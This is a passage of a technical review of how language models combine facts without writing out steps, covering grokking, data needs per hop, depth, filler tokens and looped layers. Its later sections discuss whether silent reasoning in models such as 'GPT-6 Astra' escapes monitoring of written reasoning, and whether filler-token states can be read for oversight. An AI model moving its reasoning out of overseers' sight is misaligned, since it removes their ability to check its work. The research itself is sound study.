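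$$\text{memorising: } N(1+\varphi) \qquad\qquad \text{joining: at most } 2N$$

In this experiment $N$ was 38,000 and $\varphi$ was 7.2, so memorising required storing 311,600 items, while joining required storing at most 76,000. The network learned to memorise first, but weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards smaller values during training, gradually favoured joining because it stores less.

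If this account is right, training on more two-hop questions per fact should shorten the delay, and it did. With 18 questions per fact, the network answered 96.7% of new combinations correctly before it had finished fitting its training questions. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed had no such effect. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

None of this helped with isolated facts, the 5% of facts that never appeared in a two-hop training question. The network still could not combine two of them after 2 million training steps. By the same explanation, training did not push the network to store a second copy of these facts because it never had to use them in the second hop.

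In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this more precisely by removing some facts from the second position in the training questions but leaving them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second position, although it could still use them in the first. The more often a fact appeared second in training, the sooner the network learned to answer new questions that used it there.

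Comparisons were easier than chained lookups. When Wang, Yue and colleagues trained a network to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, it succeeded even with isolated facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both and one copy of each fact is enough. Greenblatt found a similar difference in Claude Opus 4.5, which could usually add two remembered numbers but could rarely use the total to look up a chemical element.

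Grokking itself may matter less than these findings about where facts appear. The network needed more than a thousand passes over its small dataset, far more than large language models make over most of their training text. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also reports that a network can learn the two-lookup method without grokking, and that one that has grokked may still answer in some other way.

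### The cost of each extra hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended this work to three and four hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, on data about invented people linked by relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". A two-hop question might ask who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. One dataset had 250 people and 10 relations, and the other had 500 people and 20 relations.

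The network received every fact, and the number of practice questions was increased until it answered over 80% of new questions correctly. The table shows the smallest training set that was enough and its share of all the questions the dataset allows.

| Hops | Questions needed, 10 relations | Share of all questions | Questions needed, 20 relations | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
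| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The network went abruptly from failure to success as the training set grew. On three- and four-hop questions, it never scored above 13% with the training set one size smaller than the one it succeeded with. Once it had enough examples, it generalised widely. With 20 relations, it trained on 2 million of the 16 million possible four-hop questions and correctly answered every question in a sample of the rest.

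Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three chain lengths and a few training set sizes, which is too little to establish the exact curve, and they didn't try training on fewer two-hop questions. However, the amount needed grew four- or fivefold per hop with 10 relations and tenfold per hop with 20, which suggests that it depends on the number of possible relation sequences.

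A further experiment supports this. When the first two relations were the same in every four-hop question, the network learned the task from 20,000 examples, the number it had needed for two hops. The questions still required four lookups, so the length of the chain does not explain why four-hop questions had otherwise needed so many examples.

Larger networks needed just as much data. On the dataset with 10 relations, the small GPT-2 scored 9.2% on four-hop questions after 40,000 examples and 96.4% after 80,000. The large version, with about 770 million parameters, scored 11.0% and 99.6% with the same amounts of data. Starting from a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text didn't reduce the amount of data needed either.

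The order of training made a much bigger difference. When the network learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million. Even counting the 132,000 easier questions, the training set was about a ninth of its original size. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start gave only modest gains. In the staged version, the network first built the early lookups and then added later ones.

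### Why longer chains need more layers

Yao and colleagues also trained networks with two to five layers, using the training sets that had been sufficient for 12 layers. These are the accuracies in percent on the dataset with 10 relations:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Accuracy passed 90% with three layers for two-hop questions, four layers for three-hop questions and five layers for four-hop questions. Guo and colleagues' three-layer network, which was given its facts in the prompt, also needed one more layer than the number of hops.

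The network seems to need these layers because it looks up one person at a time. In a 12-layer network trained on four-hop questions, changing the state that represented the first bridge mattered most in the first layer. Changing the second bridge mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later bridges mattered in even later layers.

Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the growth in depth. In their questions, the relations come before the starting name, so a model processing the text from left to right encounters "the teacher of the instructor of" before it reaches "Jennifer". At the last few tokens, the model must then retrieve a description of the whole chain of relations from the earlier tokens.

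In the worst case, the number of chains with different effects grows exponentially with the number of hops, so the description needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the hops. Each layer can pass on only a limited number of bits. This gives a minimum number of layers $L$ for $k$ hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits used to store each number, $d$ is the length of a token's state, and $H$ is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. The proof assumes that the starting name doesn't affect where the model attends. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but don't know whether the result holds without it.

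The formula can't explain the table, because with the dimensions of the small GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million and the minimum for four hops is a tiny fraction of one layer. The proof shows that a network of fixed width eventually needs more layers for very long chains, but the evidence that a four-hop question takes about five layers comes from the experiments.

These experiments also suggest why larger versions of GPT-2 did no better. The small version already had 12 layers, more than enough for four hops, so it needed more training examples. Extra layers could still help on longer chains, or in a model that spreads each lookup over several layers.

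### People the network meets only in single facts

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training data using sentences instead of symbols. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and assigned each person one friend and one enemy. An example of a two-hop question is "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?"

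A small GPT-2 trained on these biographies answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions. After fine-tuning on both kinds of question, networks with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters performed about the same on people outside the fine-tuning data, recalling 93–94% of the single facts and answering 1% of the two-hop questions.

The researchers then split the people into two groups of 50,000 and added two-hop text about one group to pretraining. Some of this text left out the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and some named her, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". They also wrote both kinds as database entries. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the network on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the rest of that group and on the unexposed group. The table shows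 two-hop accuracy in percent for some of the versions.

| Two-hop text added to pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave it out | 54 | 1 |
| Database entries that leave it out | 71 | 1 |
| Sentences and entries of both kinds | 76 | 1 |

The 76% may have little to do with joining facts. A network trained on text that states where Marcus Halloway's friend was born can answer the question with one lookup, if it has stored "friend's birthplace" as a single fact about Marcus. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the added text teaches associations about particular people rather than a method that works for anyone.

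Two further results support this. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% even for the exposed people. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from 76% to 60% when the researchers counted only those for which the network had learned both single facts. If the network had been joining the facts, it should have been more accurate on these questions.

The failure on unexposed people is more convincing, but it covers only questions that join two isolated facts, because these people's friends and enemies were also unexposed. Zhang and colleagues' standard network almost always failed on such questions too, but it often succeeded when only the first fact was isolated and the second was practised. Karmim and colleagues didn't test that combination, which would need an unexposed person with a friend from the exposed group.

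### Seven sentences about birth years

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu found in *Physics of Language Models* that models can be slow to develop the ability to join facts, even when all the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on at least 1 trillion tokens of web text. The models include standard transformers and linear models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.

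The two-hop test has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three link other people to those people, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The last is an unfinished sentence about Bob's birth year, which the model has to complete. Random guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

All the models trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99.1% when a similar prompt stated the birth year directly. On the two-hop version, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of chance. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements.

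A score of 50% could mean that a model joined the facts in a quarter of cases and guessed in the rest, or that it ruled out one of the three years each time and guessed between the other two. Changing the wording, using other kinds of facts, or giving three worked examples first did not make the models reliable.

More web text may not be enough at this size. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 times as many tokens, failed Guo and colleagues' test of two-hop chains with a decoy. Training on the task itself works much faster. In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu, transformers with under 100 million parameters learned a synthetic multi-hop task almost perfectly from data designed to teach it. Guo and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B to follow the right chain with only 1,000 examples.

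The 8-billion-parameter transformers therefore seem large enough for the task but short of suitable training examples. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, well before 1 trillion tokens, because a skill missing from the base model may be hard to add later. Greater size could still help a model learn from ordinary text, since only the largest transformers showed any sign of progress, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so few researchers can test this.

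### When a larger network does worse

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, found that a larger network can do worse if it trains for too long. They trained networks with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on facts from databases, some real and some generated, and asked them to fill in missing facts. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the network should infer that A is C's grandfather.

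This is harder than an ordinary two-hop question because the network must discover the rule about grandfathers and the question doesn't name the steps. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

Larger networks always fitted the training facts better. After long training, the error on missing facts first fell with network size and then rose. The largest networks had overfitted, learning details of the training data that didn't help with new questions. Most of the experiments with generated data ran for 10,000 steps, or roughly 100 passes over a set of 100,000 facts.

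Stopping each network's training at its best point largely removed the problem. Larger networks could then match the best result but did not improve on it. Karmim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scaling can worsen the failure to join facts, but the 2026 version of the paper shows that this is true only under prolonged training.

Wang, Tan and colleagues then looked for the smallest network that could reach the best result on a given database. They found that its size depended on a measure they call graph search entropy:

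$$H(G) = N_e \left(\log \lambda + H^r\right)$$

$N_e$ is the number of entities, $\log \lambda$ measures how many routes become available, on average, when following links at random, and $H^r$ measures how unpredictable the link types are. The smallest sufficient network needed about 124 more parameters for each extra bit of this entropy, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. Earlier work found that a model can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, but the two figures measure different kinds of information.

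The pattern was clear only when random numbers replaced the names of entities and relations, and the results were noisier with ordinary sentences. Wang, Tan and colleagues say that their results don't apply directly to pretraining on real text. The law implies only that, for a fixed set of facts, extra parameters eventually stop helping. It is not a reason to prefer small models in general, because a richer database needs a larger network.

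*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found a related effect when researchers added new facts to the training of existing language models. The models had to extend properties across a hierarchy of categories rather than answer two-hop questions. Larger models memorised the new facts faster but generalised from them more slowly. The strongest results came from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. The paper suggests this is because a model that memorises quickly has less need to learn the pattern.

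### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Karmim and colleagues argue that implicit reasoning requires exposure to two-hop text and that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal". Yet Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra can answer questions that rely on chains probably nobody had written down before.

The two findings are compatible if a model needs practice with each fact in a suitable role but not with the whole chain. Texts often use well-known facts as steps towards something else. For example, an article might mention the capital of the country that hosted an Olympics without naming the country. A new chain of such facts resembles the new combinations of practised facts in the questions that small networks eventually answer almost perfectly.

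A frontier model would contradict the claim if it combined two facts that had appeared only separately in its training data, without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o failed such a test in 2024, when Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented couples and birthplaces. The tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Astra used real facts, so they don't show whether these models would succeed.

There is some evidence that ordinary pretraining loosens the requirement. OLMo 7B, for example, could make some use of Feng and colleagues' new facts in the second position, although it had never seen them in a two-hop question. *Latent Taxonomies* similarly found that models mostly generalised better if they had learned more general language before being trained on the new categories. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear near each other in ordinary text could replace their added sentences.

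The data requirement that Yao and colleagues measured can't apply unchanged to the latest models. In their experiments, each extra hop multiplied the number of training examples needed by about half the number of relations. With 100 relations, a model would need 50 times as many examples for each extra hop, or 125,000 times as many for five hops as for two. Real text uses far more than 100 relations, yet Astra answered a five-step question starting from Ulm in most of Subramani's attempts. Easier questions in the training text may have served as a natural curriculum, or Astra may have learned a lookup step that it can reuse with any relation.

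Allen-Zhu's results also don't predict well how the largest open models perform. The three models in Detkov and colleagues' Wikidata test made no mistakes on two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt. These models had much more training than Allen-Zhu's, including training to follow instructions, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

One way to separate the effects of size and data would be to take models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all already trained on the same ordinary text, and train them further on facts about Karmim and colleagues' 100,000 people. If the larger models could answer two-hop questions about the unexposed people, size would be helping them use facts that they had not been trained to combine. If all the models stayed at 1%, the case that exposure explains the results would be much stronger.

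## Extra computation without written steps: filler tokens, repeated questions and looped layers

A model can do more computation before it answers without writing out any steps. The simplest method is to put meaningless text after the question in the prompt. Developers can also build a network that runs its layers more than once for each token.

### Counting to 300

Filler tokens are text that adds no information, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. A model computes a state for every token it reads, so the numbers from 1 to 300 add at least 300 positions where it can process the question.

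The count doesn't give the model more layers. At each layer, attention can read only what the layer below has produced for earlier tokens. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down, so even the longest route from question to answer crosses each layer only once. Writing a step avoids this limit because the word the model writes enters again at the first layer.

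Greenblatt ran his chains of ages, elements and prizewinners with and without the count. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Two hops, no count | Two hops, with count | Three hops, no count | Three hops, with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The count seems to make each join more reliable. If every join in a three-hop question worked as often as the single join in a two-hop question, Gemini would score 21% without the count and 36% with it, which is close to its actual scores. But all the models Greenblatt tested stayed at or near chance on four-hop questions, as one might expect if filler adds no depth. Opus 4's change at three hops is too small to mean much, since guessing could score almost 5%.

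Repeating the question worked about as well. When the prompt contained no solved examples, Opus 4.5 correctly added two remembered facts 64.7% of the time, and five repeats raised this to 84.7%. One likely reason is that a model reads from left to right, so when it first processes "What element has atomic number", it hasn't yet reached the name Tesla. When it processes those words again in a second copy, it has already read the whole question.

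### What the dots contain

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for the same effect in open models, whose internal states they could also examine. They tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). The table shows accuracy in percent without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a remembered number to one in the prompt | 54 → 72 | – |
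| Add two remembered numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give the last letter of a remembered name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations in the prompt | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The first task uses simple mixed-source questions. In "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", the prompt supplies 93 and the model must recall 35. DeepSeek gained 18 points on this task, but gained most on the equations, which require no remembered facts.

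Not every model benefits. Qwen 3 480B, another very large open model, rose only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and gained nothing on addition. In an older study that Brauer and colleagues cite, Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in commercial models and found no benefit. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones.

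The logit lens reads a state as if it were the model's final output. When DeepSeek added two facts, the first number was easiest to read with this method at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, the sum was missing but both numbers were still readable, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

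To test whether the model used these states, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different remembered facts. They copied the states of 100 dots from the first question into the second. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the ranking of likely outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore influence the answer but rarely determine it alone.

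On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without filler, but with filler they were spread over more positions. This supports the view that filler adds width rather than depth. Brauer and colleagues also recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values from the states at filler positions, using another language model to choose among the 50 most strongly represented tokens. This is good news for oversight, at least on tasks this simple, because a reader would see only filler at those positions.

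### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer does add depth. It runs the tokens' states through its layers in order, as an ordinary network does, then feeds the results back through the same layers one or more times. Only then does it convert the final results into probabilities for the next token.

Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. It runs 22 layers twice, so each token goes through 44 layers of computation. The model stores the weights of only 22 layers but takes nearly as long to run as a 44-layer model.

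The second pass can solve the layer-order problem, in which a network needs a fact from a layer it has already passed. A looped network reaches that layer again, this time with the bridge entity already represented. A chain needs one pass, plus another each time a fact is in an earlier layer than the fact before it:

$$\text{passes needed} = 1 + \text{number of backward steps}$$

If each fact is in one random layer, and no two are in the same layer, the share of chains with a usable order is as follows, in percent:

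| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 96 |
| 5 | 1 | 23 | 78 |

The one-pass figures are the same for 22 layers as for 44. Under these assumptions, running 22 layers twice therefore makes many more chains usable than running 44 different layers once, for about the same computation. In practice, an ordinary network can store a second copy of a fact in a later layer, and a looped network can fail for other reasons.

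### Small looped networks on invented facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs directly in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used 40,000 invented facts and kept 5% of them out of the two-hop training questions. Ordinary networks with four and eight layers again failed to combine two of these held-out facts. A four-layer network that ran its layers twice learned to combine them, using the same amount of computation per question as the eight-layer network. It needed about 7,000 rounds through the training data, while a version that ran its layers four times needed about 2,000.

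Looping also let a network follow longer chains. With eight passes, the four-layer network learned chains of up to 16 hops, and more passes at test time extended this to 24. Kohli and colleagues introduced the chains in order of length, with 15,000 examples of each length. In a version where the number of passes varied, learning chains of up to four hops took over 1.3 million training steps, but each further hop up to 22 took fewer than 8,000, since the network mostly had to repeat the rule it had already learned.

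Too many passes made the answers worse. The network's preference for the correct answer rose to a peak and then fell, which the paper calls overthinking.

A second pass doesn't guarantee success even on two-hop questions. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used two separate groups of 500 invented entities and gave the network two-hop training questions about only one group. With two passes, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that group and 8.3% about the other. This is a harder test than holding back 5% of the facts, because half of the facts never appear in two-hop training questions.

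After the first pass, the logit lens recovered the correct bridge almost perfectly in both groups. But the bridge's state was not very similar to the list of numbers the network starts from when it reads that entity's name. The second pass therefore received an unfamiliar version of the name, much like the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected in fine-tuned models. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state and the starting list about equally between passes, accuracy in both groups approached 100% without further training. Their DiscoLoop design builds this correction into the network.

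Changing the format of the training data is an alternative to looping for isolated facts. Venuto and Venuto used it to raise an ordinary eight-layer network from near zero to complete accuracy on a smaller set of 200 entities and 20 relations. Reformatting only some of the isolated facts gave a partial improvement, and it wasn't enough on a larger dataset. A developer would therefore have to reformat a great many facts, whereas looping applies to all of them.

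### Looped language models with up to 3 billion parameters

The small networks show how looping can work, but they were trained only on invented facts. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models run their layers four times, and they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

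Looping mainly saves memory, because four passes through a 2.6-billion-parameter model take roughly as much computation as one pass through a 10-billion-parameter model. Some of the benchmark results come from versions of Ouro that write out their reasoning, so those results don't measure implicit reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues therefore used small networks to find out what looping contributes. Networks with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times, so looping didn't help them remember more facts. It did help them combine facts, as a six-layer network needed fewer training examples to answer three-hop questions about invented people when it ran its layers two or four times instead of once.

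They also prove a result about combining facts in the prompt with facts in memory. The question is whether any route connects two entities, when the prompt states some of the links and the weights store the rest. A one-layer looped network can answer in a number of passes that grows as

$$1 + \log_2 D$$

where $D$ is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between connected entities, if that length is at least 1. The logarithm appears because each pass can join pairs of routes the network has already found, which doubles their length. Two links become four, then eight.

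The network in this proof is very different from a working language model. Its state needs twice as many numbers as there are entities, and its attention can look ahead in the text. It also doesn't have to follow particular relations in order, as it would to find the city where Mara's sister works.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) combines looping with extra positions. Its method, LOTUS, adds up to 150 blank positions after the question and runs the model over them six times. During training, each position must also predict a word or symbol from a written solution. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

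| Base model | Answer only | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

LOTUS almost matched written reasoning, and the 3-billion-parameter model's hidden reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. Most of the gain didn't depend on learning to predict the written steps, since the same model scored 63.3% when trained only on final answers.

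The number of rounds made a large difference. A version trained with two rounds scored 14.6%, worse than answering at once, so extra computation can lower the score if there isn't enough of it to solve the problem. These are arithmetic problems with the numbers in the prompt, and each model trained on 385,000 examples, so the results don't show that LOTUS would help a small model combine remembered facts.

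### Whether looping explains GPT-6 Astra

Astra answered a five-step question in most of Subramani's attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. The technology publication The Information reported shortly before the model's release that Astra uses looped layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared OpenAI's approach to a published design in which the network can run the same layers many times before producing a token.

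OpenAI's statements are less specific. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention looping, but it says Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because of the model's "ability to solve problems with fewer written steps".

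Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra loops. However, Pachocki's post mentions only depth. Raschka notes that the post could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed.

Subramani suspects that looping is very helpful for silent reasoning, even if it adds little total depth. It may give the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers, and each pass can carry forward much more information than a single written token could. The table of usable orders supports the first point, since two passes through half as many layers can make more chains usable without adding depth.

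According to Subramani, OpenAI credits Astra's results to greater intelligence, not to looping or to any training against written reasoning. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain anything, because some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve and combine more facts. The size of the jump gives the objection some support. Subramani cites early estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that take people two to three minutes. That figure had been doubling roughly once a year, so Astra's gain would equal more than three years of progress.

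A sudden jump can have causes other than looping. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and argues that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its reasoning silently. He credits Astra's general performance mainly to better training methods and data. Accuracy on Greenblatt's two-hop questions had already risen steeply between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, several months before the reports about Astra.

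Experiments on small networks partly support both sides. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that a network with a few looped layers nearly matched an ordinary network of the same total depth on several synthetic reasoning tasks. This fits Raschka's view that more layers could have the same effect. But for isolated facts, Kohli and colleagues' ordinary eight-layer network failed, while their looped four-layer network succeeded.

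Astra's questions are probably closer to the first case, because they rely mostly on well-known facts that an ordinary network could have learned to use in both its early and late layers. Looping may well have contributed to Astra's results, but the evidence can't show how much. OpenAI could measure the effect by training the same model with and without looping.

### What small open models could gain

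Looping seems more promising than filler for small models. Among open models, Brauer and colleagues tested filler only on ones with at least 480 billion parameters, and one of those barely benefited. They cite earlier work in which small networks learned to use filler, but only with training designed for the task. Adding a count to 300 as filler is easy to try on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but there is little reason to expect it to help much.

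Looped models already work at 1 to 3 billion parameters. Users can't simply switch looping on in an ordinary model, because its first layer was never trained to process the last layer's output. LOTUS shows that fine-tuning can adapt an existing Llama model to looping for one kind of problem. For general use, Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from the start worked better than converting an ordinary one. Very small models may not benefit. In one comparison that Raschka describes, the ordinary design did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters.

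More passes also don't always help. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the smaller Ouro model scored 41.2% after one pass, 60.4% after two and 67.5% after four, the most it had used in training. After eight, its score fell to 64.5%. The one-pass score is low partly because Ouro learned to rely on later passes, so the gain over an ordinary model of the same size is smaller than these figures suggest.

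Looping would be most useful to a small model that has stored the relevant facts but can't combine them. It wouldn't increase the amount the model can store. If the figure of 2 bits per parameter holds at larger sizes, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro can store about 5 billion bits, however many times it runs its layers. Any facts beyond that would still have to come from the prompt.
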